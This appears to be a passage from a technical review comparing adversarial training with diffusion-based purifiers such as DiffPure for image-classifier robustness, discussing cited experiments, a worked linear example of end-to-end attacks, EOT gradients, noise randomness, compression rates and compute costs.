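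In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) model training as a game in which attacker and defender take turns making their best response. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The game has a single equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither side gains by changing its choice, and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust. The result is a reason not to take convergence for granted, but it can't be used to predict how deep networks will behave, because real training takes many small steps instead of complete best responses.

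Other proofs describe what successful adversarial training changes inside a network. *Feature Purification* (2020) studies two-layer ReLU networks on certain classification tasks. Ordinary training leaves "small dense mixtures" in the hidden weights, so a neuron that mainly detects one feature also responds weakly to many others. These weak responses matter little on clean inputs, but an attacker can make them add up. Adversarial training removes these mixtures. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves a similar result in another simplified model, where a network can be accurate on clean inputs without purifying its features but must purify them to reach a low adversarial loss.

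The best evidence on purifiers comes from changing their training data. Training the RTFE on attacks through the whole pipeline brought it close to adversarial training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, ran a more controlled test on two versions of DiffPure. The DDPM version adds fresh noise at every denoising step, while the DDIM version adds noise only at the start. They fine-tuned each version on different kinds of images, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and ten EOT samples per step. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

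| Pictures used for fine-tuning | DDPM version | DDIM version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27 | 43.16 |
| Clean pictures | 47.27 | 41.41 |
| Pictures perturbed using pixel error | 46.97 | 40.92 |
| Pictures perturbed to raise the classifier's loss | 51.46 | 47.85 |

Only the perturbations aimed at the classifier raised accuracy, by four to five points. More training and larger pixel errors had no effect. The same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% with DiffPure's own, larger diffusion model. Kassis and colleagues attribute the 62.11% to Liu and colleagues' test of DiffPure, but it appears to belong to the fine-tuned version. If so, their comparison overstates the drop to 48.05%.

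### A worked example of the larger network

When a purifier g is differentiable, f(g(x)) is a larger network. If nobody trained that network to resist attacks, there is little reason to expect it to. An example with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, shows how the network can fail even if the purifier works perfectly.

Class A has one clean example at (0.4, 0.1) and class B has one at (1.2, −0.7). Both points lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, which plays the part of the set of natural pictures. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.3. The purifier moves every input to the nearest point on the line:

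$$g(x) = x - \frac{x_1 + x_2 - 0.5}{2}\,(1,\,1)$$

The classifier computes the score x₁ + 4x₂ and predicts A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The score is 0.8 at A and −1.6 at B, so the classifier labels both clean examples correctly.

A grey-box attacker who starts at A uses the classifier's gradient, (1, 4), to lower both coordinates by 0.3. The result is (0.1, −0.2), with a score of −0.7, which fools the bare classifier. The purifier then adds 0.3 to each coordinate and restores A exactly, so the defence fully stops this attack.

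An end-to-end attacker multiplies the classifier's gradient by the transposed Jacobian of the purifier:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

To lower the score, the attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which gives (0.7, −0.2). This point lies on the line, so the purifier does not change it. Its score is −0.1, and the system outputs B.

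The score −x₁ + x₂ + 1.1 also classifies both clean examples correctly. It is 0.8 at A, and the most damaging permitted change lowers it by 0.3 + 0.3, to 0.2. No attack within the budget can succeed. Both scores have the same clean accuracy, but adversarial training favours this one because only it still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change.

For any linear score, the budget at which A fails is the score at A divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

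| System | Complete formula | Score at A | Budget at which A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier alone | x₁ + 4x₂ | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Purifier and standard classifier | −1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Robust classifier alone | −x₁ + x₂ + 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The purifier helps by raising the budget the attacker needs from 0.16 to 0.27. It removes every change that leads away from the line, but the classifier still puts the boundary between the classes too close to A. The robust score puts the boundary halfway between A and B. No classifier could protect both examples beyond a budget of 0.4, because an attacker with that budget can turn either one into the point (0.8, −0.3).

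Putting the purifier in front of the robust classifier changes nothing, because the classifier's score depends only on the difference between the coordinates, which the projection preserves. Training the standard classifier on attacks through the purifier could also move the boundary to the middle. In this example, the weakness comes from the training, and the purifier does not prevent robustness.

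The arithmetic proves that a defence can return every input to the set of natural pictures and still fail. Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness in Defense-GAN, where the generator's own outputs included adversarial examples. Proving that a particular new purifier is vulnerable still requires a successful attack on it.

### What DiffBreak's theorem establishes

Kassis and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for diffusion purifiers in Theorem 3.1 of *DiffBreak*. It concerns the probability that the system gives a wrong answer, averaged over the purifier's random noise:

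$$Q(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - M_y(\hat{x})\right]$$

Here x̂ is a purified version of x, and M_y(x̂) is the probability that the classifier gives it the correct label y. If the purifier is smooth enough to exchange the gradient and the average, the gradient of Q has two equivalent forms. The proof follows the whole denoising path, but its end point is enough to show the idea:

$$\nabla_x Q(x) = \int \left(1 - M_y(\hat{x})\right)\nabla_x\,p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,d\hat{x} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x M_y(\hat{x})\right]$$

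In the integral, p(x̂ | x) is the probability density of the purifier's outputs. The classifier always gives the same output the same label, so the attacker can raise Q only by making the purifier produce misclassified images more often. The last expression is the average gradient that EOT estimates.

The theorem therefore proves that EOT with exact gradients gives the right direction for steering the purifier's output. It is worded as if the attacker were "modifying the parameters" of the diffusion network, but the network's weights never change during the attack. The notation treats the network's dependence on its input as part of the parameters.

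Kassis and colleagues argue that this refutes the idea that diffusion models return attacked pictures to the natural distribution, because an attacker can exploit the network's imperfections. But steering doesn't require imperfections. They quote a result for an ideal diffusion model, which produces a purified picture with probability

$$\Pr(\hat{x}\mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x})\,\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

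where p(x̂) is the density of natural pictures and α is the share of the original signal that remains in the noisy picture's variance. This probability depends on x, so an attacker can steer even an ideal purifier towards natural pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The point (0.7, −0.2) in the worked example plays the same role. The theorem does not show that the outputs stop looking natural.

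The theorem also doesn't put a lower bound on how often attacks succeed. It doesn't include the perturbation budget, the size of the gradient or the value of Q after many steps. The same proof applies to the Gaussian noise in randomised smoothing, which can certify that no sufficiently small ℓ2 change will alter its majority vote, so the theorem cannot imply that attacks generally work.

Success rates have to be measured experimentally. Kassis and colleagues found that 39.45% of pictures survived attack under a majority vote, even when the attack used exact gradients. Their conclusion that specialised losses are unnecessary also rests partly on experiments, because following the correct gradient of Q may not lead to its maximum.

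### How much of the robustness is randomness

Liu and colleagues tested how much DiffPure relies on unpredictability by giving the attacker some of the random numbers in advance. The table shows the DDPM version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| The initial noise | 45.41 |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25 |
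| All of it | 16.80 |

Knowing the initial noise hardly helped the attacker here, but it removed almost all the robustness in the DDIM version, which has no other noise. The DDIM result is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of DiffPure, that the initial noise washes out the perturbation. If that were enough, the defence should work nearly as well when the attacker knows the noise.

The 47.27% is too high, because accuracy fell to 41.02% when the attack used 200 steps and 20 EOT samples instead of 20 steps and 10 samples. The known-noise figures come from the shorter attack, so the 30-point difference is only a rough measure of what randomness contributes.

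In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) independently fixed the random numbers during both the attack and the test. They used PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and BPDA on ImageNet at 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Random noise, no EOT | Random noise, with EOT | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

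BPDA often misses the weaknesses of diffusion purifiers, so the true fixed-noise figure for ImageNet could be well below 29.5%.

Liu and Wei attribute the difference to gradient masking. They describe EOT as a transfer attack, because it optimises a perturbation against an average over many random draws, and the perturbation is then tested on a single new one. They compared EOT perturbations with the best one they could find for a fixed draw. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.17. Two perturbations made for different fixed draws had a similarity of 0.08. The extra robustness from randomness shrank as similarity increased.

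Whether this should count as masking depends on whether the attacker can predict the noise. If a white-box attacker can't predict the next draw, a perturbation that works for only one draw is of little use. The fixed-noise result measures how well the purifier would work without its randomness, so it doesn't prove that EOT overlooked a better attack.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a single direction works for all noise by letting the attacker know 128 possible sets of noise and attack all of them at once. The classifier's loss rose much less than when the attacker knew the exact set, which they take as evidence against such a direction. But they used one-step FGSM on 128 images, and an attack with more steps might find a direction that one step misses. An attacker who can predict the random number generator, or submit the same image repeatedly, would also get closer to the fixed-noise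 result.

Liu and colleagues compare adversarial training with DiffPure by plotting the classifier's loss as the perturbation grows. For DiffPure, the loss rises gently along the direction EOT finds and steeply along the direction found when the noise is known. For adversarially trained networks, the loss tends to stay flat in all directions. These networks usually have no randomness, so fixing the noise would lower DiffPure's score but not theirs, and their lead would widen.

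Fine-tuning on attacks aimed at the classifier improved DiffPure's accuracy with both known and random noise, and flattened the loss. Adding more randomness also improved accuracy under ordinary white-box attack but somewhat reduced clean accuracy, as the robustness–invariance trade-off would suggest.

### Compression and the robustness that remains

In Liu and Wei's test, about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures survived the attack even with the noise fixed. Their explanation starts from the average ℓ2 distance between attacked pictures and their clean originals, which surprisingly rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Diffusion purifiers thus move pictures away from the originals, as some denoisers do.

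Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own noise. Liu and Wei took a neighbourhood of slightly changed pictures with a radius of 1.00 and purified them all. With different noise each time, the radius grew to 3.28. With the same noise, it shrank to 0.24. For a given draw, the purifier moves the whole neighbourhood to a new place and makes the differences within it smaller. Liu and Wei measure this with the compression rate:

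$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

A compression rate of 0.25 means that the purifier shrinks a perturbation to a quarter of its size. If this shrinking protects the classifier, robustness should be predictable without attacking the purifier. For each picture, Liu and Wei first found the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier alone. The classifier should still label the picture correctly if the attacker's budget, multiplied by the compression rate, is smaller than that perturbation. The table compares these predictions with measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with fixed noise.

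| Purifier | Average compression rate | Predicted accuracy (%) | Measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| DDPM, reverse process only | 0.195 | 40.9 | 34.9 |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

The predictions are in the right order and fairly close, although two are too high. The average rate comes from random perturbations, while an attacker looks for the ones that the purifier compresses least. In Liu and Wei's mathematical analysis, as in the simple model of DiffPure, these perturbations lie in the directions where natural pictures vary a lot. The projection in the worked example is the extreme case, with a compression rate of zero away from the line and one along it.

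Liu and Wei strengthened compression in the DDPM version by increasing the amount of noise and denoising. The compression rate fell from 0.552 to 0.201 and accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 35.3%, but too much noise lowers clean accuracy. Adversarial training avoids this trade-off because it can move the boundary between classes instead of shrinking the differences between pictures.

### Easier gradients and more stable scores

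An attack on an adversarially trained network needs one ordinary backward pass per step. Purifiers are often harder to differentiate. Nine of the 11 diffusion purifiers that Wang and colleagues list tend to run out of memory during backpropagation, and another is not differentiable. Researchers therefore began with approximate gradients, and approximation errors usually make a defence look stronger than it is, as Du and colleagues also warn. Early tests of adversarial training could use the right gradient from the start, so later attacks exposed fewer new weaknesses.

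The same pattern appears within adversarial training. Variants such as feature scattering, whose cross-entropy gradients misdirected the attack, lost far more robust accuracy under AutoAttack than plain PGD training did. Usable gradients are therefore a better predictor of a stable score than the defence's name.

Better measurement explains why purifiers' scores fell, but not why so many fell below those of adversarial training. HGD is as easy to differentiate as a classifier, yet it kept almost no accuracy under end-to-end attack. Better measurement revealed an existing weakness, and the other explanations are needed to account for it.

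### Survivorship

Adversarial training might also seem dependable because researchers have forgotten the versions that failed. Most of the versions now used as baselines held up against AutoAttack. Cascade adversarial training and the bilateral variants rarely appear in comparisons, and thermometer encoding is usually counted as a failed pre-processor, although its strongest version also used adversarial training. Researchers tend to attack purifiers with unusually good reported results, which are more likely to be wrong.

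This probably overstates how stable adversarial training is as a family. Many of the networks that lost more than 11 points under AutoAttack were trained with methods their developers called adversarial training, so the label alone is not evidence that a new variant will hold up as well as PGD training has.

But selection cannot easily explain the whole difference. Athalye and colleagues chose their nine defences by conference and type of claim, before anyone knew which would hold up, and only the two based on adversarial training kept their reported accuracy. Two is a small number, but the PGD network of Mądry and colleagues is firmer evidence, because it was a prominent target from the start and lost only three points under AutoAttack. Selection should also have favoured purifiers. If only the successful versions of a defence remain in use, years of new purifiers should have produced one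 that matches the best adversarially trained networks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 under exact gradients, but none has yet done so.

### Unequal compute

Attacks on purifiers take far more computation. For a purifier with 100 denoising steps, an attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples needs 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion network per image, and as many backward passes. Attacking 1,024 ImageNet images with these settings took Liu and colleagues about seven days on eight GPUs. They suggest that the computation required also burdens real attackers, but Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument.

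Researchers have tested purifiers using fewer attack steps, samples or pictures. Using fewer pictures makes the purifier's score noisier without biasing it, but using fewer steps or samples weakens the attack and makes the score too high. Attacking both defences equally hard would therefore most likely widen adversarial training's lead.

A more serious objection is that the defences did not have equal training compute. Without the synthetic images used to train the best CIFAR-10 networks, PGD training and TRADES kept 44% and 53% accuracy under AutoAttack, while DiffPure kept roughly 40% to 48% under attacks with good gradients. Most of adversarial training's current lead of nearly 30 points therefore came after researchers began using much more data and larger networks. DiffPure also had resources, such as a pretrained generator, but its developers did not use them to train against attacks.

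Purifiers trained on attacks have usually received only brief fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning by Liu and colleagues raised DiffPure's accuracy under their longer attack from 48.93% to 55.76%. On ImageNet, eight epochs of fine-tuning raised it only from 35.31% to 35.83%. They suspect that larger gains would require more model capacity and data, as they did for adversarial training. No published experiment appears to have trained a diffusion purifier against full end-to-end attacks on that scale, so it is unknown how much of the gap this would close.
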